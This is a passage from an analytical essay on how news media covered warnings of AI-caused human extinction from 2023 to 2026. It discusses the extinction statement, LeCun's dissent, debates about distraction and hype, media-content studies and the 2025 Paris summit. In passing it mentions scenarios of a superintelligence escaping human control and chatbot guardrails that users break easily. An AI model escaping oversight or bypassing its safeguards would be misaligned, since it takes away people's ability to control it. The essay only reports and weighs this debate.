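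The pause letter's main weakness was that people could sign it only because they worried about fake news or lost jobs. The short text avoided this problem, so its signatories' agreement was clear, but it was also narrow because the text left out how likely extinction was, when it might happen and what anyone should do. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent could sign beside someone who put it at 50 percent, and a chief executive could sign and keep building new models.

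The centre's press release began "Top AI Scientists Warn" and described the risk as "on scale with nuclear war". This went further than the statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority but did not estimate how large the risk was. Some outlets emphasised the executives who signed rather than the scientists. The German broadcaster DW headlined its report *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (DW, 2023), and IT Brew called the list a who's who of corporate leaders. Executives' signatures raised the question of what their companies stood to gain, which soon became a dispute of its own. The day after the statement's release, Pringle reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work.

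TIME's 12 June issue had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. The technology site Techdirt later cited the cover in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* as the height of a headline competition. A week after the issue, MIT Technology Review's newsletter, which OODA Loop reposted, said that the public conversation had moved in six months from chatbots writing sea shanties to human extinction, and that a once extreme view was now "a mainstream talking point".

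### Who the newspapers quoted

Nerlich's survey shows how the speakers changed. On 8 June, Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". There were over 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear rise from around 2017. Nerlich then looked at the roughly 200 from British newspapers and described who was prominent in them:

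| Years | Prominent in the British articles |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Michio Kaku, Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom |
| 2012 | Martin Rees and the Cambridge centre |
| 2014–2015 | Stephen Hawking and his coauthors, Elon Musk, Bostrom, Rees |
| 2017–2018 | Musk, Bostrom, and 26 experts who wrote a report on malicious uses of AI |
| 2020–2022 | Toby Ord, Rees |
| 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, signatories of the two open statements |

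Before 2023, the best-known people warning about superintelligent AI were mostly physicists and philosophers, along with one entrepreneur. AI researchers had been worried for years, as Scott Alexander's list showed in 2015, but in 2023 they became the focus of the coverage.

After Hinton joined the warnings, critics mostly stopped disputing the speakers' competence and began to question their judgement and motives instead. The investor Marc Andreessen divided them into zealots and cynics who wanted regulation to hold back their competitors. In an editorial that June, Nature complained that talk of doomsday distracted from present harms. The objection about competence kept some of its force, because a prize for work on neural networks is better evidence of understanding neural networks than of understanding machines far more capable than any that existed in 2023.

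The survey has several limits. A search for "existential risk" misses any article that says only "extinction" or "the end of the human race". Bill Joy's warning was in the London Times in 2000, but the first British result is from 2007, so part of the later rise may reflect wider use of the phrase. The search also finds articles that mention the subject only in passing, a problem Horváthová (2025) often met in a pilot for *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation on British coverage. Newspapers were also writing much more about AI in general, and Nerlich's totals do not show whether existential risk took up a larger share of that coverage. Nerlich called the survey a scratch on the surface, and the table reflects one reader's impression of 200 articles, not a count of quotations.

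### LeCun's dissent

LeCun, who shared the prize with Hinton and Bengio, disagreed with them from the start. "Nope. I did not sign this letter," he tweeted in March, adding that he disagreed with its premise. He later deleted the tweet. In April he and Andrew Ng argued against the pause in an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat.

In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain, probably within a few decades. But he thought the chatbots of the time were the wrong place to start. They had learned from about a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day some 22,000 years, yet they understood the world only superficially. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which no AI could yet do. LeCun expected future systems to have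 a different design and people to be able to control them, so he thought it was too early to discuss making them safe. He compared it to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car.

He also thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would fail to give it good goals. He said governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Ng added that a government can order a company to shut down its servers, whereas nobody can take back a virus once it has escaped.

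That June, LeCun made his case to reporters in Paris. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) gives the fullest account. LeCun called it preposterous that people might stumble into building a superintelligence that escaped before they noticed. He was confident that nobody would be stupid enough to give such power to a system without first testing it thoroughly in isolation. Asking about AI safety now, he said, was like asking in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which careful engineering later made extremely reliable.

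LeCun was right that nobody can write detailed safety rules for a machine that does not exist. But his comparison with turbojets has the same weakness as Brown and Duguid's with nuclear power, since engineers could learn from turbojet failures because society survived them. His confidence about testing is also a prediction about how companies behave under competition, which designing neural networks does not teach. Winfield and others had signed the pause letter because they thought companies were already releasing systems without understanding them. Ng's point about servers also has a weakness, because a government cannot shut down every copy of a leaked model. Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had tried to restrict its LLaMA model to selected researchers, but the complete model leaked online.

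LeCun told the reporters that within a few years developers would almost completely abandon large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but at the end of 2026 the leading companies were still building on them. This weakens his claim that it was too early to worry, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about control.

LeCun had a stake in the dispute, as did the executives on the other side. His employer, Meta, was giving away many of its models, and strict licensing would have made that harder. Kahn thought it was probably no coincidence that LeCun's employer favoured open models. Still, LeCun had published his argument about dominance in 2019, well before the fight over licensing, so Meta's strategy in 2023 cannot fully explain his position.

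The headlines did little to help readers choose between LeCun and Hinton. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, used "A.I. godfather" for LeCun, and so did Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*. The nickname made LeCun's denial sound as authoritative as it had made Hinton's warning sound. Signatures didn't settle the matter either, because in July BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, organised an open letter rejecting what Fortune (2023) called the "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

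During the April discussion, an audience member had asked what to make of Bengio signing the pause letter when LeCun opposed it. LeCun replied that Bengio, an old friend, had slightly different political opinions and disliked companies controlling a technology for profit. That may explain why Bengio signed the pause letter, but hardly why he signed a statement about extinction two months later.

In October, Hinton and Bengio joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Ng told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks. VentureBeat reported a milder criticism from LeCun, who said some of the companies' leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and had a "superiority complex" that made them think only they could build AI safely. He then posted a photograph of himself with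 Hinton and Bengio, and wrote in the caption that people can disagree about important things and still be good friends.

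## Do the warnings distract from present harms or serve the industry?

By the summer of 2023, two complaints about the warnings had become common. One, the distraction argument, was that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and surveillance. The other was that the warnings are good for business, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and reporters publicize it for free. Critics often make both complaints together, as they did again in autumn 2026. But the two need different evidence, because warnings could crowd out other subjects even if everyone who gave them were sincere and had nothing to sell, and a company could profit from a warning that took no attention away from anything else.

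### The Nature editorial

Two weeks after Hinton's resignation became public, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, told readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They wrote that experts had warned about AI's present risks for years and that those risks were "real and here now".

In late June the editors of *Nature* took the same side in "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which compared the talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial argued that such talk encourages nations to race each other to develop AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the talk lets a small group of executives and technologists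 dominate the discussion. The editorial therefore combined the complaint that the warnings distract from present harms with the complaint that they serve the industry.

Ryan Calo had already made the distraction argument in 2017, and Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, heard it from many of the 25 scholars they interviewed in the summer of 2020. These scholars thought the public got two kinds of story about AI, in which it either solved everything or took over, and that both hid what the technology could actually do. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies. Chubb and colleagues are clear that they studied scholars' beliefs, and the interviews cannot show whether the public was in fact distracted.

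### How unlikely a catastrophe must be

Huw Price, a philosopher who had helped found Cambridge's centre for existential risk, replied to the journal Nature in July 2023 with *Nature and the Machines*, written with Matthew Connelly. He developed the reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

The later title is his slogan for a rule of risk management, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already follow this rule when they treat many patients with harmless symptoms as possible heart attacks, because sending home one patient who is having a heart attack is much worse than doing some unnecessary tests.

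Price used commercial aviation to suggest how low the acceptable risk of extinction should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, a flight has roughly one chance in 10 million of ending in one. He offered this as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that threatens the species.

The number is less useful than the rule. It is a risk per flight, and Price does not explain whether the equivalent for AI is a risk per year, per system or for the whole enterprise. It also has no natural lower limit. A one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, while the same chance of losing a plane with 150 people on board amounts to 0.000015. Anyone who judges risks only by expected deaths will therefore want a much lower limit for AI, and would eventually have to take seriously any scenario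 with enough deaths, however improbable.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that it is not relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, which is 500,000 times his limit. But people don't need a special rule to worry about a 5 percent chance of extinction. Many critics doubt that such estimates mean anything, and the slogan can't resolve that doubt.

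Price answers that safety decisions often depend on rough expert judgement. He gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100. Price admits that the comparison is loose, because the engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence.

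Price argues persuasively against the editorial's word "fearmongering". Nature's editors had no evidence that could justify such confidence, and some of the people they dismissed, such as Stuart Russell, were leading scientists in the field. Price also argues that the burden of proof falls mainly on those who dismiss the danger, since missing a catastrophe does far more harm than raising a false alarm. That seems right when the precaution requires little sacrifice, as when a government funds research, but it is less convincing when the precaution is a ban on useful technology. And if the warnings really did push present harms aside, a false alarm would hurt people too.

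The rule also establishes only that somebody should examine the risk. An editor could accept it and still think that extinction had been on enough front pages. Price replies to the distraction argument that people can care about both kinds of risk, and should, because the same regulation has to deal with both. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in TIME that August, made a similar case and argued that fixing current problems could help to prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the political and social effects of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse. These are good reasons to care about both kinds of risk, but they are not evidence that people do care about both.

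### Three experiments

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

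Depending on the experiment, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing outcomes such as existential and immediate harms, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some will appear significant by chance, so they also applied a stricter test that allows for this. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant under the stricter test.

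| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures for immediate harm should be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In June, with a larger American sample, the effect disappeared. In February, the headlines made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, as though bad news about AI in one respect made it look worse in others.

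Participants in June also rated AI as more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't stop people from worrying about bias or fraud. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a year of heavy coverage, because participants read only five headlines in one sitting. The control group had also lived through 2023, so any distraction from that year's news would have affected both groups. And the rating scales let people worry about everything at once, while an editor has to leave one story off the front page to make room for another.

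*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they affect institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

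### Legislators' time and research money

American politicians still addressed present harms after the warnings of extinction, which suggests that the warnings had not taken over politics. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced at the end of October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November of that year, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and interference in elections.

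Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies and governments do address these problems.

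Money did not obviously move away from present harms either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the warnings of spring 2023.

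All of these figures are weaker evidence because interest in AI of every kind was growing. Work on present harms might have received even more money and attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the August awards may reflect decisions from before the warnings.

Swoboda and colleagues defend the warnings against the distraction argument. As they reconstruct it, the argument claims that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies steer the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They accept that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that the warnings caused this. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the money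 and the alarm, and add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms.

One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The point about ChatGPT is still sound. But their version of the argument depends on investors, executives and politicians, and leaves out the simpler complaint that newspapers have limited space.

### How much of the news was about extinction

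News coverage is the easiest of these things to measure. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The number of articles rose from 132 to 842 a month, and the share containing any language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

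To find out what the danger was, two annotators read 400 sentences containing such language, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences that mentioned the "risks" or "dangers" of AI without explaining what might happen or to whom also roughly doubled, to a little under a third. Some of the writers may have had extinction in mind without saying so. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, so it misses most of the reaction to that statement.

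The most direct count is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the AI model GPT-4o to identify articles that reported a negative effect and to categorize the effects. They found 16,312 such articles, many of which reported more than one kind of harm.

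| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
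| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles covered existential risk, less than 3 percent of the AI articles in the sample and too few to have pushed most other subjects out of the news. Of the present harms in the table, only the environment received less coverage than extinction, about a quarter as much. A critic could reasonably call that a bad choice by editors, but the count does not show that coverage of extinction replaced coverage of the environment.

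The count has several weaknesses. GPT-4o put about 15 percent of the effects in a test sample into a plainly wrong category, and the researchers dropped half of their 12 categories because it handled them badly. They also could not include articles behind paywalls, so they would probably have missed pieces such as Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI", the most-read story on the Financial Times website on the day it appeared. An average over almost three years hides peaks such as the one in spring 2023. Counting articles also gives TIME's "The End of Humanity" cover story the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page.

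Readers may also seek out the frightening articles. In 2023 a Guardian journalist reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Articles about extinction may therefore have made up a larger share of what the public read than of what newspapers published.

An outlet's politics made a fairly small difference to its coverage. In the 27-country sample, 9.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk, against 6.8 percent from left-wing ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same three researchers, also reports a difference in language. When right-wing American outlets wrote about failures of AI safety, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets wrote about flawed products, such as a chatbot whose guardrails users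 could easily break. Counting all of these articles as "AI safety" would hide that difference.

If anything drew press attention away from present harms, it was more likely business news than warnings of extinction. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) analysed 10,902 headlines on ChatGPT and AI. Over 65 percent of the most frequent words concerned big technology companies, while topics such as jobs, diversity, ethics and copyright accounted for 6 percent.

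### What companies gain from fear

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". In Scientific American in 2023, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender accused both companies and alarmists of hype. They wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI had published claims about GPT-4's intelligence that nobody could check, and that "AI doomers" then cited this "junk science" as evidence that machines might go rogue. They were right that outsiders could not check the claims, because OpenAI would not describe the data it had trained the model on. But AI has improved so much since 2023 that it is now hard to dismiss claims about its growing abilities as fantasy.

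Critics disagree about how companies benefit from the warnings. An article in The Conversation argued that established companies want regulation because rushed rules hold back smaller competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested that the government license those it trusted to train AI, and the head of a rival company called licences "a kinda moat". Nature's editors, by contrast, thought that fear of an all-powerful machine weakens the case for regulation. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that such fears reinforce "calls for unregulated progress". Both accounts may be true, since a company could want licences for its rivals and freedom for itself. But the claim that the warnings serve the industry is difficult to test if it predicts both more regulation and less.

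*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the one-sentence statement, argued that the executives who signed it should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments if they sincerely believed that existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone. They did not, but they could have been sincerely afraid and kept building because they thought the danger was further off or expected competitors to carry on regardless. Even LeCun thought some of them were genuinely worried.

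In a 2024 essay quoted in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave several reasons for having concentrated on AI's risks rather than its benefits. One was that AI companies that talk about the benefits "can come off like propagandists". The way executives talk cannot settle whether their warnings are meant as publicity. A critic can take Amodei's remark as an admission that warnings make better publicity than praise, but someone truly frightened of the technology would also talk mostly about its risks.

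Doubts about motive do not show that the warning is wrong. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* compared the executives' statement to a burglar lecturing you about the locks on your house, but still called the danger "very real indeed". The charge of commercial motive also applies only to people with something to sell. Wiener had no AI company, and many of the 2023 signatories were academics.

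### Do reporters repeat what companies tell them?

There is better evidence that journalists rely on the industry. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who was director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed that evidence in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). A 2018 British study found that nearly 60 percent of articles on AI were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of their sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found very few critical voices in their country's established media, and a review of 30 studies found mostly positive coverage that treated AI as an economic story.

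These studies support the complaint that reporters repeat companies' claims, but those claims are mostly positive ones about products. The studies are not evidence that companies use reporters to spread fear, and most of them predate ChatGPT.

Other researchers have found the press less dependent on the industry. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) studied 1,588 articles from American, British, German and Swiss newspapers in the two years before ChatGPT. Their coders noted who offered each interpretation of AI in an article. Journalists offered 62.6 percent, people from business 13.4 percent and scientists 11.5 percent. The researchers had expected people from business to speak much more than scientists, and concluded that they did not. This does not quite contradict the British study, since journalists can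 write in their own voice about something they learned from a press release.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they dispute the common view that journalists simply hyped AI. The newspapers reported doubts and power struggles, and all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. But the papers treated AI's arrival as inevitable, which Magalhães thinks served the interests of big technology companies.

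That criticism applies to many of the warnings too. If superintelligence is inevitable and the only question is whether people will survive it, there is little reason to ask whether companies should build it. The pause letter at least raised that question, though it called for a pause of only six months.

### The networks behind the warnings

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks reporters have been too trusting of the people who give the warnings. Weiss-Blatt's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, published in Freethink, argues that news stories rarely mention the two overlapping movements behind many of the warnings. Rationalists, who gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, try to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists try to find the ways of giving that do the most good. Weiss-Blatt says three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan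 Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, are responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt thinks reporters should always ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who funds the work.

Those are sensible questions. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, and knowing that would have helped readers judge the pause letter more than knowing that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed it. Disclosing donors would also help readers see when organisations that appear independent share one.

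Weiss-Blatt is less convincing on how far the networks explain the warnings. Wiener and Good issued their warnings decades before either movement existed. Donors may also fund work on a danger because they already believe in it, in which case their funding doesn't explain where the belief came from. Weiss-Blatt also writes that frightening stories have far outweighed hopeful ones. That fits the British headlines that Roe and Perkins collected in early 2023, but not the mostly positive coverage in the studies Nielsen reviewed.

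Some of Weiss-Blatt's evidence weakens the charge that the executives' warnings are commercial hype. Freethink quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as writing in November 2024 that the site's ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. One of his examples is Shane Legg, an early contributor to the site who later co-founded DeepMind. If Habryka is right, some of these people took up ideas about dangerous AI before they had an AI product to sell, which makes it less likely that they invented the fear as marketing, though they may still profit from it.

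People who call the warnings a distraction can have interests too. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and expressed scepticism about futuristic predictions.

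## 2024 to August 2026: fading attention and its return

During 2024, several journalists who followed the warnings wrote that talk of extinction had gone out of fashion. By early 2025, politicians were discussing AI mainly as a competition for investment. It is harder to tell whether newspapers printed less about extinction, because counts of their articles either stop too early or cover all kinds of AI risk.

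### Whether the coverage fell

The news site Axios quickly changed its tone. On 27 February 2024, it wrote in *Behind the Curtain* (2024) that most people dismissed the idea of AI wiping out the human species, but that it was worth pausing to hear the warnings of those building it. Less than three months later, when Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, Axios published *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024). Sutskever had been the company's last influential leader known to question Sam Altman's push to release AI quickly.

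OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* attributed the fading attention to the tech industry, whose "practical and prosperous vision" had drowned out the warnings. In Techdirt's *2024*, a follow-up to its review of the previous year's AI panic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote that the panic had reached a peak "and then fell down". A reader commented that it was, if anything, higher than before.

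Most of these articles are about influence rather than press coverage. Axios wrote about who ran OpenAI. Weiss-Blatt's main examples were laws: the European Union's AI Act, whose lead author had come to think it might be too strict, and SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. People who lose a fight in a boardroom or a legislature can still get regular press coverage, sometimes because they lost.

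Later impressions of how much attention the subject was getting contradict one another. In *Apocalypse Now?*, a Fox News column from October, Kurtz (2025) asked why the media were "suddenly freaking out about AI", and began with a New York Times article about a prompt that could end the world. Five months later, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) said in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Three days later, *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the subject, opened in cinemas. Weiss-Blatt collected its reviews. Reviewers praised the film's access to leading figures but often found it too deferential to them, and one thought the first half played like "an overlong advertisement for the technology".

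Counts of news coverage would be better evidence. The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* describes a collection of newspaper articles from 1980 to 2023 that linked the word "apocalypse" to nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. In 2023, more articles linked it to AI than to nuclear war for the first time. That supports the idea of a peak, but the collection ends that year, so it cannot show a decline. The 27-country count by Allaham and colleagues cannot show one either, because it runs to October 2024 and gives one figure for the whole period.

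In the only yearly series that continues through 2025, the share of Wall Street Journal articles containing at least one term for AI and at least one for risk rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. The increase was sharpest after 2022. The series comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026), which searched 387,051 articles.

The search was broad. Its risk words included "uncertainty", "fear" and "crisis", so an article about nervous investors in AI companies could easily qualify. Shen used a program to sort the articles into 18 recurring topics and read the 20 most typical articles in each. In four topics, at most three of the 20 discussed any harm from AI. Shen matched the other 14 to a standard list of AI risks. They fit the categories for privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm, but none fit the category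 for unsafe or failing AI systems, which would include loss of control. The newspaper did print articles on that subject, including one headed "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction", but they were apparently too few, or too scattered among other subjects, to form their own topic.

The Journal wrote more and more about AI and risk, but extinction was at most a small part of that coverage. Extinction's share of AI coverage probably fell after 2023, given how much else there was to report. The number of articles about extinction may also have fallen, but nobody has shown this.

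Most of the people who noticed a fade or a revival were also writing about North American media, which are unusually cautious about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the moral of each of 8,924 articles on AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral. That gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers controlled for how negative each article was, so most of it came from the gloominess of North American news in general. North American outlets were negative in 33.1 percent of their articles about AI, compared with 40.8 percent of a sample on other subjects.

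The press can be cautious about AI without writing about extinction. Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk appeared in 6.7 percent of North American articles on AI's negative effects and 9 percent of European ones.

### Paris and the language of opportunity

Governments held their first AI summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. By the third, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the name had changed to the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the American vice president, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

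The change was clearest in Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the one-sentence statement's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In Paris she announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI.

In Entman's terms, the politicians had replaced every part of the frame. At Bletchley the problem was that AI might become dangerous, the cause was that nobody understood the most advanced models, and the remedy was to test them. In Paris the problem was falling behind, the cause was too much regulation or too little money, and the remedy was to build. The politicians could make this change without arguing that the earlier warnings were wrong. Vance did not rebut Hinton or Bengio, and a reporter covering his speech had no particular reason to call either of them.

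About 60 countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and dealt inadequately with national security, while Vance had attacked excessive regulation. These objections were almost opposite, but news coverage grouped the two countries together for refusing to sign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Three days after it ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

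The Paris summit probably confirmed this shift more than it caused it. Newsom had vetoed the California bill five months earlier, and by December Weiss-Blatt was already describing a "vibe shift in Washington". In January the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model, which made competition with China the obvious story before the summit began.

Bareis and colleagues write that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. That claim is very hard to reconcile with what Vance said in Paris, or with Andreessen's description of the people giving the warnings as zealots and cynics.

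### What a Nobel Prize in Physics certifies

On 8 October 2024, Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hinton used the attention to repeat his worry that such systems could get out of control.

Journalists quickly began introducing Hinton as a Nobel laureate. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) opens by calling him the "godfather of AI" and a "computer scientist and Nobel laureate", and reports his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades. Campaigners did the same. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, describes him on its page of quotations as a Nobel Prize winner first and a Turing Award laureate second.

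The order makes sense for a general audience, since far more people have heard of the Nobel Prize. But the Nobel adds almost nothing to what the Turing Award had already established, that Hinton is one of the people who made neural networks work. Its announcement on 8 October didn't change what he knew about controlling superintelligence. A physics Nobel also doesn't give every winner the same authority, as headline writers showed in 2014 when they ignored Frank Wilczek's.

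The Nobel Prize did change Hinton's standing relative to Yann LeCun, his fellow Turing laureate. Hinton now had a better-known prize, though it was awarded for old work unrelated to their disagreement over AI risk.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises, then looked for the premises on which optimists and pessimists clashed. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about present facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both accepted the current state of the technology and regarded extinction as unacceptable, but they differed over how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

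A Nobel Prize is good evidence about the first kind of question. The committee rewards discoveries, often decades later, that have held up, and it does not check whether a laureate forecasts well. Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed, as he admitted in 2023.

His estimate of 10 to 20 percent may also not have been purely his own. ControlAI's page quotes him as saying in June 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent, but did not say so because other people thought it was lower. If he was still adjusting for their views when he gave the 10 to 20 percent figure, newspapers were presenting a partly combined estimate as the laureate's own judgement. That may make it a better estimate, since one expert's guess is usually worse than the combined guesses of several, but readers should have been told.

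Three of the five experts whom Snoswell and colleagues asked said that AI does not pose an existential risk. Neither five people chosen by an editor nor one laureate can represent a profession. Bareis and colleagues argue that acclaimed scientists give the idea of existential risk "considerable legitimacy and media attention". They are probably right, though they do not measure this effect. They also complain that the 81 academic papers they reviewed made bold claims with too little support, and a scientist's prize is not evidence for such claims.

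### Three warnings in one year

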